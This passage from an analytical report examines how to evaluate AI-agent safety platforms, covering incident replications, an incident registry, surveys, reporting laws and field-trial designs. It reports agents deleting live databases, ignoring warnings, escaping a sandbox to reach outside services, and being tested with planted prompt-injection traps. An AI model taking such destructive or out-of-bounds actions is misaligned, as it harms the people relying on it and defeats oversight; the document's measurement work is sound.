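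| What the researchers added | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
| A note with the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| The user's rule, restated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A note with the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |

The 2% is for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions with the full warning. Extra text alone, in the form of a neutral note, made almost no difference. Adding a safe way to do the task didn't help much either unless the user pointed it out.

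A platform could supply such warnings, perhaps by labelling any tool that can reach live data. But somebody would first have to discover the hazard, and anyone who knows that the tests erase the live database could give the tests a different database. Warnings also work only if the model acts on them. In 22 of 49 harmful sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the dangerous step right after reading a warning, so blocking an irreversible action is safer than warning about it.

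### How far the replications can be trusted

ROGUE-AI's builders have to fill gaps in the incident reports, which seldom include the agent's instructions or the conversation before the harm. Twelve replications never reproduced the harm, mostly because such details were missing. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from their records alone, the two versions agreed in only 6 cases on whether the incident repeated. In 7 other replications, the control differed from the incident version in more than the hazard, so part of the measured effect may come from those other differences.

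The tests also ran mostly in one simple harness, and real products may behave differently. Wang and colleagues checked this by running OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code through ten of the destructive incidents. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, close to the results for the same models in the simple harness. All the harm came from one incident, in which an agent copied empty placeholder files and then deleted the folder that held them.

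A replication doesn't show how often the hazard occurs in real companies, and, as with the Replit deletion, it can't prove what happened in the original incident.

### A third arm: the hazard with the platform

The method needs only one addition to test a claim like Boitano's. Besides the version with the hazard and the version without it, researchers would run a third version with both the hazard and the platform. The platform's effect is the drop in harm between the first version and the third:

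$$\delta_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H),\ \text{no platform}] - \Pr[h \mid do(H),\ \text{platform}]$$

Suppose a vendor claims that its platform would have prevented the Replit deletion. Independent testers choose a model that often repeats the mistake and run it 30 times in each version. They might get:

| Version | Runs with harm | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, no platform | 12 of 30 | 40% | 25% to 58% |
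| No hazard, no platform | 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 11% |
| Hazard and platform | 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 11% |

If the platform made no difference, a gap as large as 12 to 0 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 such experiments. The testers could be confident that the platform reduced the harm in this environment, but not that it eliminated it. When there is no harm in $n$ runs, the method that Wang and colleagues use puts the upper bound at

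$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{3.84}{30 + 3.84} \approx 11\%$$

This bound is slightly more cautious than the rule of three, which gives 10%. It means the platform might still allow the deletion as often as about once in nine attempts. Getting the bound below 1% would take 381 runs without any harm.

The other two versions guard against different mistakes. Running the hazard without the platform stops a vendor from taking credit for preventing harm that a cautious model like GPT-5.6-luna would have avoided anyway. If the version without the hazard also produced harm, the shared database couldn't be the whole explanation, and the testers would have to rebuild the incident.

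The result would depend most on who writes the policy, because a writer who knows how the incident ended would again have the benefit of hindsight. To measure this effect, the testers could run the third version in two batches. The first would use a policy written by someone who has seen only what the company knew the day before the incident, and the second would use one written by someone who knows everything about it. If the platform stops none of the deletions in the first batch and all of them in the second, it can enforce the necessary rule, but the company would still have had to think of that rule.

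Testers would also need to run the platform on the version without the hazard and count the tasks agents complete. They should choose a range of incidents in advance and publish all the results, including those for adapted versions. Wang and colleagues could test a model on their whole collection for between $0.54 and $47, so installing and configuring the platform would probably cost far more than the runs.

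Anyone could start testing these platforms with the rebuilt message board from the Hugging Face incident, where 11 of 35 agents posted requests for help when no platform was in place. Running the same agents inside OpenShell, with a policy written by someone who has not read about the breach, would show whether the platform stops them from contacting each other.

The escape itself is harder to test. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators need to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour in similar situations. OpenAI has locked away the research model behind most of the attack, and only OpenAI knows the full set-up of its old sandbox. The company could rebuild that sandbox on a sealed network, with stand-ins for Hugging Face and the package service, and let outside testers run it with and without NVIDIA's platform.

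## What can public incident records tell us?

Rebuilding an incident can show what causes a harm, but not how often the harm happens. A buyer can't learn that from public catalogues of agent incidents, or learn whether companies that use a platform have fewer incidents, because the catalogues contain only published cases and don't count total agent activity. They are much better for finding kinds of failure that the tests have missed.

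### How Kumar and colleagues built their registry

The Agent Incident Registry, dated September 2026, contains 487 records of events that became public from 2022 onwards. Kumar and four colleagues at the software company Anaconda compiled it. They disclose that Anaconda sells agent-security products, which is a conflict of interest.

The compilers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers and the press, and found 602 candidates. Many described the same event, so they merged 115 duplicates, which left 487. Each record needed a source that the compilers could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation from it. They left out another 52 leads that had no such source. Each event gets one record, so an attack campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as a mistake that hurt one customer.

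The labels cover how the event became public, whether the agent itself acted, and whether anybody suffered real harm. One curator decided the labels, and a second person checked all 487 records. The second person could see the existing labels, so the check doesn't show whether two people working separately would have agreed.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
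| Field attacks, including attempts | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| No-attacker failures | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosures, in which someone reports a flaw so that the vendor can fix it | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

### Why 24% is not a failure rate

Kumar and colleagues limited their main analysis to the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved real harm. That percentage is a share of published records, and we can't use it to estimate how often agents cause harm because the registry doesn't record how much they are used.

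The share of records involving real harm also depends on who publishes, so it can change even when agents' behavior doesn't. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Without that site, the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources, it rises to 40%.

Comparisons within the registry have the same problem. Among assistants that need a person's approval for important actions, 2 of 25 records involved real harm (8%), compared with 32 of 59 for fully autonomous agents (54%). This difference can't show whether approval prevents harm, because 23 of the 25 approval records are disclosures or demonstrations, which rarely involve harm whatever the product. If we count only field attacks and no-attacker failures, 2 of 2 approval records and 30 of 33 fully autonomous records involved real harm, and two cases are far too few to judge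 approval.

For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how any control performed. Kumar and colleagues therefore left controls out of their statistics and rule out using the registry to estimate how well controls work. Better descriptions of each failure wouldn't fully solve this, because companies seldom report a control that held. Suppose a permission check stops 990 of 1,000 harmful actions. The press might report the 10 it misses but almost certainly not the 990 it stops, so the check would appear to fail every time in the public record.

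### How reported incidents can rise while harm falls

A company that installs a platform may also start to notice failures it used to miss. The number of incidents it reports, $R$, depends on three things:

$$R = N \times h \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $h$ is the rate of harmful events per task, and $d$ is the share of those events that somebody notices. A platform can lower $h$ and raise $d$ at the same time.

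Suppose the retailer's agent handles 100,000 tickets a year and pays 100 wrongful refunds, of which staff notice 10. The retailer installs a platform that prevents half of the wrongful refunds and keeps records that help staff find most of the others. A year later, pleased with the results, it gives the agent three times as many tickets:

| | Before the platform | First year with it | Second year with it |
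|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Wrongful refunds | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Share that staff notice | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Incidents reported | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| Wrongful refunds per 100,000 tickets | 100 | 50 | 50 |

In the first year, reported incidents quadruple although wrongful refunds halve. By the second year, there are 12 times as many reports as before the platform. There are also more wrongful refunds than before, because the agent has been given more work, although each ticket is half as likely to lead to one. The platform still prevents about 150 wrongful refunds, but the totals don't show this.

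Dividing by the number of tickets would correct for the growth but not for the better detection, so reported incidents per 100,000 tickets would still rise from 10 to 40. To correct for both, the retailer could have people check a random sample of tickets the same way each year, so that the count doesn't depend on the platform's records.

A drop in reported incidents can also be misleading. A company that stopped keeping logs would report fewer incidents, and a vendor could then advertise the drop as an improvement in safety.

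### What company surveys measure

Companies know about incidents they never publish, so surveys might fill some of the gap. In recent surveys, the share of companies that have had an agent incident ranges from 20% to 98%. The low figure is for breaches and comes from a survey of more than 160 security leaders, reported in SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents*. The high figure is for "disruptive" incidents at companies that already run agents, and comes from a press release on the site of the Australian news agency AAP.

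Two surveys by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, show how much wording can matter. In the first, 88% of 750 technology leaders said their firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving agents in the past year (Gravitee, 2026). The respondents came from US and British firms with at least 250 employees and answered in December 2025, according to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*. In the later survey of 900 leaders, 52% said their firms had "experienced" one, according to DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The second figure apparently leaves out firms that only suspected an incident, which could explain much or all of the drop.

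Both surveys counted firms that had at least one incident, and that share tends to rise with the number of agents. DIGIT reports that the share of organisations running more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16% between April and November 2026. If each agent has an independent chance $p$ of causing an incident in a year, the chance that a firm with $N$ agents has at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A firm with 50 agents, each with a 1% risk of an incident, has a 39% chance of at least one incident. If it halves the risk per agent and expands to 150 agents, that chance rises to 53%. In a survey of many such firms, the share reporting an incident would rise, which would make agents seem more dangerous even though each had become safer.

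Respondents also may not know the right answer. Only one in eight organisations in Gravitee's later survey could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), 82% of organisations had found agents they didn't know they had, and an organisation can't count the tasks of agents it doesn't know about.

The Cloud Security Alliance survey also reported that 65% of organisations had had "AI agent-related" incidents. Token Security, which sells protection for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Its *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes these as incidents involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", which could include ordinary automation with no language model. Infosecurity Magazine reported the figure under the headline *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity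 Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, although Token Security's description says only that an agent or workflow was involved. A few months earlier, the Alliance had got a figure of 47% in a survey paid for by a different vendor, Zenity, according to its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).

VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* is more useful because it separates confirmed incidents from near misses. Of 107 companies surveyed in June 2026, 18% had a confirmed incident and 36% had only a near miss. The headline figure of 54% combines the two groups, so it would count a company whose controls caught every harmful action alongside companies that had confirmed incidents.

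VentureBeat also reports a comparison close to the one a buyer wants. Among companies where agents shared credentials, 47 of 74 (64%) had an incident or a near miss, compared with 9 of 22 (41%) where every agent had its own identity. Separate identities could well help, but with so few companies, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 46 percentage points. The two groups may also differ in how many agents they run and how closely they watch them. VentureBeat acknowledges that respondents selected themselves and that the association doesn't prove cause.

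Incident catalogues can include survey figures. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. One entry, OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), summarises an industry report in which 32% of organisations had breaches involving APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. According to the monitor's own explanation, the article describes no specific incident. A count of the monitor's entries therefore includes news coverage as well as events.

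### What aviation does with voluntary reports

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in aviation have sent voluntary, confidential safety reports to NASA since 1976, but these reports aren't used to estimate how often things go wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, offers people limited immunity from penalties in return for reporting. It advises against using the reports for distributions or trends because nobody verifies most of them, some groups are readier to report than others, and the reports cover only some of the events that people could have reported. However, it considers them potentially "very effective" for identifying hazards.

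Aviation has also struggled to measure safety incidents with surveys. NASA surveyed pilots to track them, but a review judged the data unfit for measuring rates or trends, according to *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009). Aviation had licensed pilots and recorded flights, so a quick online survey about agents is unlikely to do better.

Confidential reports have an advantage over a catalogue like the Agent Incident Registry. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* argues that such a system lets people ask why a failure happened and often get an answer. Kumar and colleagues had to rely on published information. The proposed SAFE exchange for agent incidents could ask the company directly, but its totals would be no better for measuring how often agents fail.

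### Finding what the tests leave out

The registry, like aviation's reports, is good for finding hazards. A single published case shows that a kind of failure can happen, and a buyer can then check whether a benchmark tests for it.

Kumar and colleagues did this for InjecAgent, an older benchmark for prompt injection. It has 1,054 cases, made by combining 17 tools a user might call with 62 attacks. The registry divides agents' weak points into 12 "attack surfaces", and InjecAgent's cases correspond to three of them:

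| Attack surface | InjecAgent cases |
|---|---|
| Assistants for office work | 434 |
| Agents that use a web browser | 434 |
| Coding agents | 186 |
| The other nine, including MCP servers, agents' stored memory and groups of agents | 0 |

Every InjecAgent case also involves an attacker, whereas the registry has 92 failures without one. These include agents that ran destructive commands or published material nobody had told them to publish. Testing for such failures would mean changing the agent's workload, permissions or system state, without using hostile text.

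Other collections support the case for such tests. The share of cases with no outside attacker varies, but it is more than half in each collection. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a security vendor's analysis of more than 7,200 public reports, found no outside attacker in 188 of 344 verified cases (55%). The share was 62% among the registry's records in which the agent acted and caused real harm, and 86% among the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. The three collections probably share many cases, so they are not independent confirmations.

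The retailer could use the registry as a checklist. Its support agent is an office assistant that reaches the parcel carrier through an MCP server, so the retailer should ask a vendor for test results on both surfaces, with and without an attacker. It shouldn't base the number of tests for each surface on the number of records, because a surface with few records may be safe or researchers may have hardly looked at it.

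### What companies must report by law

Voluntary reporting misses incidents that companies prefer to keep quiet. Legal duties to report could make the records more complete, but those now in force cover only some of the ways an agent can cause harm.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report later, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. The requirement could apply to a vendor if intruders broke into its agent software. It probably wouldn't apply to a deletion like Replit's, in which nobody exploited a flaw. The EU's data protection law normally gives a company 72 hours to report a leak of personal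 data, whether an agent or an employee caused it.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act comes closer, because it doesn't require an attacker. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a grave disruption of critical infrastructure. Infor.pl's *AI popełniła poważny błąd* gives the usual deadline as 15 days, with 10 days for a death and two for the most serious cases. But "high-risk" refers to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, so the rule normally wouldn't cover a refund agent.

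The EU has also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* described the delay as a proposal in January, and the National Law Review reported that it took effect in July. Article 73 may have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident involves one system failing once. A form based on that assumption would suit the Replit deletion but not the Hugging Face breach, which involved many agents over several days.

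Other governments are considering wider duties. Australia has accepted advice to consider mandatory reporting after an OpenAI agent gained access to data from a government agency in June. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, OpenAI learned of the case in August and told the government in mid-September. In the United States, TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that a new White House task force told AI companies on 10 October to report runaway agents to federal authorities immediately or face consequences. The legal force of that instruction is unclear.

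None of these measures would clearly require the retailer to report a wrongful refund. Reporting under them also starts with a serious event, so it would reveal little about the work that agents completed without trouble.

### What a useful incident report would contain

A report could help to evaluate controls if it recorded how each one behaved, along with how much work the agent did. Suppose the retailer's agent refunds the same customer $60 three times for one lamp. The report might look like this:

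| Field | The retailer's entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 25,000 tickets and 2,000 refunds this quarter | Turns a count into a rate |
| Controls in force | A $100 limit per refund; a person approves anything larger; a sandbox | Shows which controls had a chance to help |
| Whether each control fired | The limit allowed all three refunds; the approval rule didn't apply; the sandbox saw nothing unusual | Separates a broken control from a missing one |
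| Severity | $120 overpaid; $60 recovered | Keeps small losses apart from disasters |
| Near misses | The limit blocked 14 other refunds this quarter, 9 of them wrongful | Records the controls that held |
| How the company found out | An employee compared refunds with orders | Shows whether better detection explains a rise in reports |

The near-miss entry also includes five false blocks, because 5 of the 14 blocked refunds were legitimate. Someone would have to review the refunds to know this.

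An incident record needs to show more than whether a control fired, because the control may have been absent, missed the danger, raised an alert that staff dismissed, or stopped the action. In June, before the Hugging Face breach, a security tool raised an alert, but OpenAI's staff let the run continue. Recording this as "monitoring failed" would suggest buying a better monitor, when the more urgent fix was to change how staff responded to alerts.

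Incident reports alone can't supply the exposure figures needed to calculate a failure rate, such as the number of tickets handled. If companies gave their ticket counts only after an incident, the quarters without incidents would be left out and the failure rate would look too high. Suppose ten retailers each handle 25,000 tickets a quarter and one of them has an incident. The true rate is one in 250,000 tickets, but the rate calculated from the only report filed would be one in 25,000. Every company in the scheme would therefore need to report its exposure and the controls it uses each quarter, even when it had no incidents. SAFE could ask its members for this in confidence and publish only the totals.

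## What field study would show that a platform reduces incidents?

The most convincing evidence would come from a trial that randomly chooses which firms switch on a platform's controls and counts harm the same way in all of them. Even if every company reported its incidents and exposure each quarter, the reports could show only that firms with a platform have fewer incidents, not that the platform is the reason, because firms that buy one may already be more careful. The trial would need about 50 large firms because serious incidents are rare. A single firm could still learn a good deal by planting harmless test hazards.

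A brief search of research papers turned up no field study that compares incidents with and without an agent platform. The closest results were developers' reports on controls in live use. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter against malicious users and off-topic requests, reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2%. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail from the security company Sangfor that missed 15 kinds of threat in customers' live traffic between April and June 2026. An automatic updating system closed 14 of those gaps. These figures measure how well one product sorts requests and how quickly another gets repaired, but not how much harm customers would have suffered without the products.

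### Defining harm, work and the comparison

The quantity a buyer wants is the rate of harm with the platform divided by the rate for the same work without it:

$$\text{rate ratio} = \frac{H_1/E_1}{H_0/E_0}$$

Here $H$ is the amount of harm and $E$ is the exposure, with 1 for the platform and 0 for the comparison. A ratio of 0.5 means the platform halves the rate. Researchers should define each term before they see any data, because the definitions can determine the result.

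Suppose one group of agents makes ten mistaken refunds of $60 and another deletes a database that costs $500,000 to rebuild. The second group has fewer incidents but a far higher cost. Cost is closer to what a company cares about, but a single disaster can make up most of a year's total, so a study based on cost would need even more data. A reasonable compromise is to count incidents above a set severity, such as a $1,000 loss or a leak of personal data, and report the total cost separately.

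The study could measure exposure in deployment-years, where one deployment-year is one agent set up for one job and running for a year. But a platform that kept agents idle half the time might halve the harm per deployment-year just by halving the work, so the study should also report harm per completed task.

Agents running without the platform should still have the firm's usual controls. Few firms run agents with no controls, and a comparison with such a firm would make almost any product look good.

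### Four designs for one firm

A firm might want to know whether a platform would reduce serious incidents. If it has 200 agent deployments, each with a 2% chance of a serious incident in a year, it would expect about four a year.

In a randomized study, the firm picks 100 of 200 deployments at random, puts them on the platform and leaves the rest as they are. Careful and careless teams should end up about equally in both groups. The main weakness is spillover, since deployments in one firm share databases, credentials and staff. If the platform stops an agent from corrupting a shared database, the agents without the platform benefit too, and the platform's effect looks smaller than it is.

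Leaving half the deployments without the platform is ethical only while nobody knows whether it helps. Those deployments should keep their existing controls, and the firm should exclude from the study any agent whose mistakes could injure someone. Customers also bear some of the risk without having agreed to the experiment.

**Staged rollout in random order.** The firm gives the platform to every deployment eventually, but draws lots for who gets it first:

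| Quarter | Deployments with the platform | Deployments without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | 50 | 150 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 150 | 50 |
| 5 | 200 | 0 |

Many software teams already release changes in stages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes "canary" releases, in which a team gradually applies a change to more of its work and reverses it if warning signs appear. Randomly choosing which parts get the change first would turn this practice into an experiment with little extra work.

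The main weakness is that other things change while the platform is being rolled out. Suppose the platform does nothing, but a better model arrives at the start of quarter 4 and halves incidents everywhere. Most of the work with the platform happens after that date, and most of the work without it happens before. Combining all five quarters would therefore make the platform appear to cut incidents by 32%. Comparing deployments within the same quarter avoids this problem, but the first and last quarters then provide no comparison.

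*FIRE* (2026), a paper on safeguards for software experiments connected to live systems, reports a simple before-and-after comparison that could be mistaken for evidence that the safeguards prevented faults. Of the experiments measured, 46% came before the safeguards were rolled out and 46% came after. Faults still occurred after the rollout, but the recorded burden from them fell to zero. The paper rightly describes this as "not a causal estimate" of a reduction in the underlying fault rate.

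A staged rollout is easier to defend ethically because everyone eventually gets the platform. The firm must be willing to stop the rollout if the platform causes problems, such as blocking urgent work.

If the firm lets its teams choose whether to adopt the platform, it can **compare changes between adopters and non-adopters**. Suppose 80 deployments adopt it and 120 don't. Near misses per deployment fall from 3.0 to 1.5 a year among adopters and from 2.0 to 1.6 among the rest. The adopters' rate fell by 1.5 and the others' by 0.4, so the platform's estimated effect is a reduction of 1.1 near misses per deployment per year.

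The platform deserves that credit only if incidents in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This is often not the case, because teams tend to buy protection after an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually better whatever they buy. Several years of earlier data would help show whether incidents in the two groups had been rising and falling together.

The ethical problems are smaller because the researchers don't decide who gets protection. They would still handle records of people's mistakes, and they should warn teams without the platform if they discover a serious danger.

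In **record-only mode**, the firm installs the platform on all 200 deployments, but the platform only logs what it would have blocked. *CAVA* (2026), a proposal for verifying agents' actions, recommends starting a deployment this way. At the end of the year, the firm checks which of its four or so incidents the platform flagged in advance and how many legitimate actions the platform would have blocked.

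This design avoids differences between groups because each deployment is compared with itself. Its main weakness is that nobody sees what the agent would have done after a block. If the platform had blocked a refund, the agent might have given up, asked a person or sent a gift card instead. A flag therefore shows only that the platform might have prevented the incident.

Record-only mode also raises the hardest ethical question of the four, because the firm could receive a warning about a harmful action and still let it happen. Before the study starts, the firm should at least agree on a short list of actions that the platform will stop even during the study, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

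### How many deployments a study needs

If the platform halves the incident rate, the firm would expect two incidents without the platform and one with it from 100 deployments in each group over a year. Chance could easily hide this difference, because there is about a 39% probability that the group with the platform would have at least as many incidents as the group without it.

The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that would wrongly find one only 5% of the time if there were none. For incident rates $a$ and $b$ per deployment-year, each group, or arm, then needs about

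$$\frac{7.84\,(a+b)}{(a-b)^2}$$

deployment-years. The 7.84 comes from the two standards: $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, with 1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%.

Detecting a drop in the incident rate from 0.02 to 0.01 per deployment-year would take about 2,350 deployment-years of data per arm, which the imagined firm would need more than 23 years to collect. Even if the platform prevented every incident, each arm would need about 390 deployment-years. Detecting a drop in near misses from 2 to 1 per deployment-year would take only 24 deployment-years per arm. The amount of data needed depends on the number of events, and both studies of a halved rate would expect about 47 events in the arm without the platform and half as many in the other.

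These figures assume that all the deployments come from similar firms. In practice, one firm may have careful engineers and good backups while another lets its agents do almost anything. If researchers assign whole firms at random, the careful ones could end up mostly in one arm. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula that allows for this. The number of firms needed in each arm is

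$$c = 1 + 7.84\,\frac{(a+b)/y + k^2(a^2+b^2)}{(a-b)^2}$$

where $y$ is the number of deployment-years each firm contributes and $k$ measures how much firms' true rates vary. It is the standard deviation of those rates divided by their average.

Nobody knows $k$ for agent incidents. Solomon, Robele and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*, used the same formula for a trial in rural Ethiopia, and report that $k$ is often 0.25 or less and seldom above 0.5 for health outcomes. Firms' agents may well vary more than that. If each firm contributes 200 deployment-years, the formula gives:

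| How much firms vary ($k$) | Firms per arm to detect incidents halving from 0.02 to 0.01 | Firms per arm to detect near misses halving from 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 11 |
| 1 | 52 | 41 |

At a $k$ of 0.5, the incident study needs 4,600 deployment-years per arm instead of 2,350, and the near-miss study needs 2,200 instead of 24. In the near-miss study, each firm supplies hundreds of near misses, so almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between firms, and adding deployments at the same firms hardly helps. Fourteen firms per arm with 10 deployments each would work as well as 11 firms with 200 each, using about a sixteenth as many deployments.

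Randomizing deployments within each firm would remove most of this problem, because each firm would have its own comparison group, but it would bring back the spillover. Researchers could also measure every firm before the trial and adjust the results for those baseline measurements. Rutterford and colleagues call baseline measurement arguably the strongest way to reduce the effect of clustering.

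### When near misses can stand in for harm

Measuring near misses makes a study much cheaper, but counting all of them would give the wrong answer because they include harmful actions that the platform blocks. A platform that stops 300 mistaken deletions adds 300 near misses to the record while preventing up to 300 incidents.

Researchers should instead count near misses that got past every control but did no lasting harm because of luck or a quick repair. For example, an agent might delete customer records that staff restore from a backup an hour later. A fall in these near misses from 2 to 1 per deployment-year would be a good sign, provided two further conditions hold.

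First, the study needs to detect near misses equally well in both arms. It could run the same logging in both, or have people check a random sample of finished work.

The second is that near misses turn into harm equally often in both arms. At the rates used here, there is one incident for every 100 near misses. Suppose the platform catches wrongly labelled tickets, which make up half of the near misses, but none of the mistaken deletions that cause the serious losses. Near misses would halve and incidents would stay the same. Counting only near misses that could have caused a serious loss, or reporting each type of near miss separately, would reduce this risk.

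Checking the second condition requires enough real incidents to see whether near misses and incidents rise and fall together. Near misses were supposed to replace this kind of expensive study, but it is still worth doing once. If a large trial finds that a certain kind of near miss falls when harm falls, later trials of similar platforms could rely on that kind of near miss with more confidence.

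### Planting hazards to get enough events

A firm can also create its own test cases by placing harmless traps in its agents' work. It might send a support agent a fake complaint with a hidden instruction in the receipt, or give a coding agent a task whose tests would erase a database that looks live but holds fake data. The firm then records how often its agents do the damage with and without the platform.

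This takes far fewer deployments. Suppose agents fall for 30% of the traps without the platform and 15% with it. If every trap were independent, 118 per arm would be enough. They aren't, because an agent that falls for one trap is more likely to fall for the next. Rutterford and colleagues give a multiplier for yes-or-no results like these, called the design effect:

$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

If each deployment has $n = 12$ traps over the year and the correlation $\rho$ between them is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.1. Each arm of the study would then need about 250 traps, or 21 deployments, which the imagined firm could easily supply.

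Incidents recreated in a laboratory also show how agents respond to a hazard, but planted incidents test the platform as the firm has set it up, with its own policies, data and staff. The people who write the policies should not know what the planted incidents are. These incidents must not be able to reach real customers or move real money, and the firm should tell its staff that tests take place, but not when.

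Like laboratory replications, traps don't show how often agents meet a hazard in ordinary work. To estimate the real rate of harm $\lambda$, the firm would need that figure too for each kind of hazard $h$:

$$\lambda = \sum_h f_h\,p_h$$

Here $f_h$ is how often the hazard arises per deployment-year, and $p_h$ is the chance that the agent causes harm when it does. If a shared live database turns up once in 50 deployment-years and agents wipe it 30% of the time, this hazard adds 0.006 incidents per deployment-year. A platform that halves the 30% would prevent 0.003 incidents per deployment-year. A platform that scores high on rare hazards may therefore prevent fewer incidents than one that modestly reduces harm from a common hazard. The sum also omits any hazards that nobody thought to plant.

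### What a trial of phishing training found

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. For years, companies have sent their employees fake ones and shown a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested whether these lessons work, using 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. The employer randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. It sent each employee one fake email a month for eight months in 2023, using ten different emails in all.

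Training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. In the statistical model, trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of clicking, with a 95% interval from 5% to about 14%, so the effect was probably real but small.

The choice of email mattered much more than the training. About 31% of recipients clicked on an email about vacation policy, compared with under 2% for one about an Outlook password. If an employer with no control group had sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June, clicks would have fallen by more than 90%, and the employer might have credited the training. Ho and colleagues note that some earlier studies reporting falling click rates had no true control group. A vendor would make the same mistake if it planted hard hazards before installing its platform and easy ones afterwards.

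The trial also helps explain why good laboratory results may not last in the field. Volunteers in one earlier laboratory study spent 15 minutes on training. At UC San Diego Health, more than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Similarly, a platform that works well when the vendor's engineers configure it might become less effective if a busy customer later loosens the policy to stop complaints about blocked work. A field study should count that customer in the platform's arm, because loosening the policy is part of how companies use the product.

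A study that looks only at customers who use the platform properly may mistake their own carefulness for an effect of the platform. In the phishing trial, employees who had finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who were shown one and didn't finish, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with. They found no such benefit from finishing the static lessons, which suggests that carefulness isn't the whole explanation. The random assignment can't settle the question, because employees chose for themselves whether to finish.

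Even this well-designed trial measured clicks rather than breaches, so its results don't show how many breaches the training prevented. It also had a practical problem that researchers studying agents should expect. In two of the months, an email filter quarantined nearly all the fake messages to part of the control group, and the researchers had to discard that data. Researchers who plant hazards for agents should check that each one reached its agent, because otherwise a hazard that never arrived will count as a success.

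### Why fewer insurance claims can mislead

The British evidence on Cyber Essentials looks much more impressive. This government-backed certificate covers five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) quotes an official figure that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later gave a figure of 92%, based on data from the company that provides the certificate's free insurance. The government said in a press release that the lower number of claims was "proving it works".

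Fewer claims among certified firms don't prove that the certificate reduces incidents, because firms chose whether to get it. Suppose that careful firms make 1 claim per 1,000 policies each year, careless firms make 10, and the certificate changes nothing. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of uncertified firms are, the certified group makes 1.45 claims per 1,000 policies, about 80% fewer than the uncertified group's 7.3.

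Pye Tait Consulting found some support for this explanation. Certified firms thought it highly likely that they would have put the same protections in place anyway, and Pye Tait writes that these firms "may be more predisposed to being cyber secure". But only 16% gave better security as their main reason for first getting certified, while 35% named a contract that required it. Many firms therefore got certified for reasons other than being careful about security, although firms that win government contracts may differ from the rest in other ways.

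The protections are sensible, and the certificate may well reduce claims. A fairer test would look at firms that bid for contracts requiring the certificate. Researchers could compare the change in claims among firms that narrowly won and had to get certified with the change among firms that narrowly lost and stayed uncertified. Insurers of AI agents could run the same comparison if large customers began to require a particular platform.

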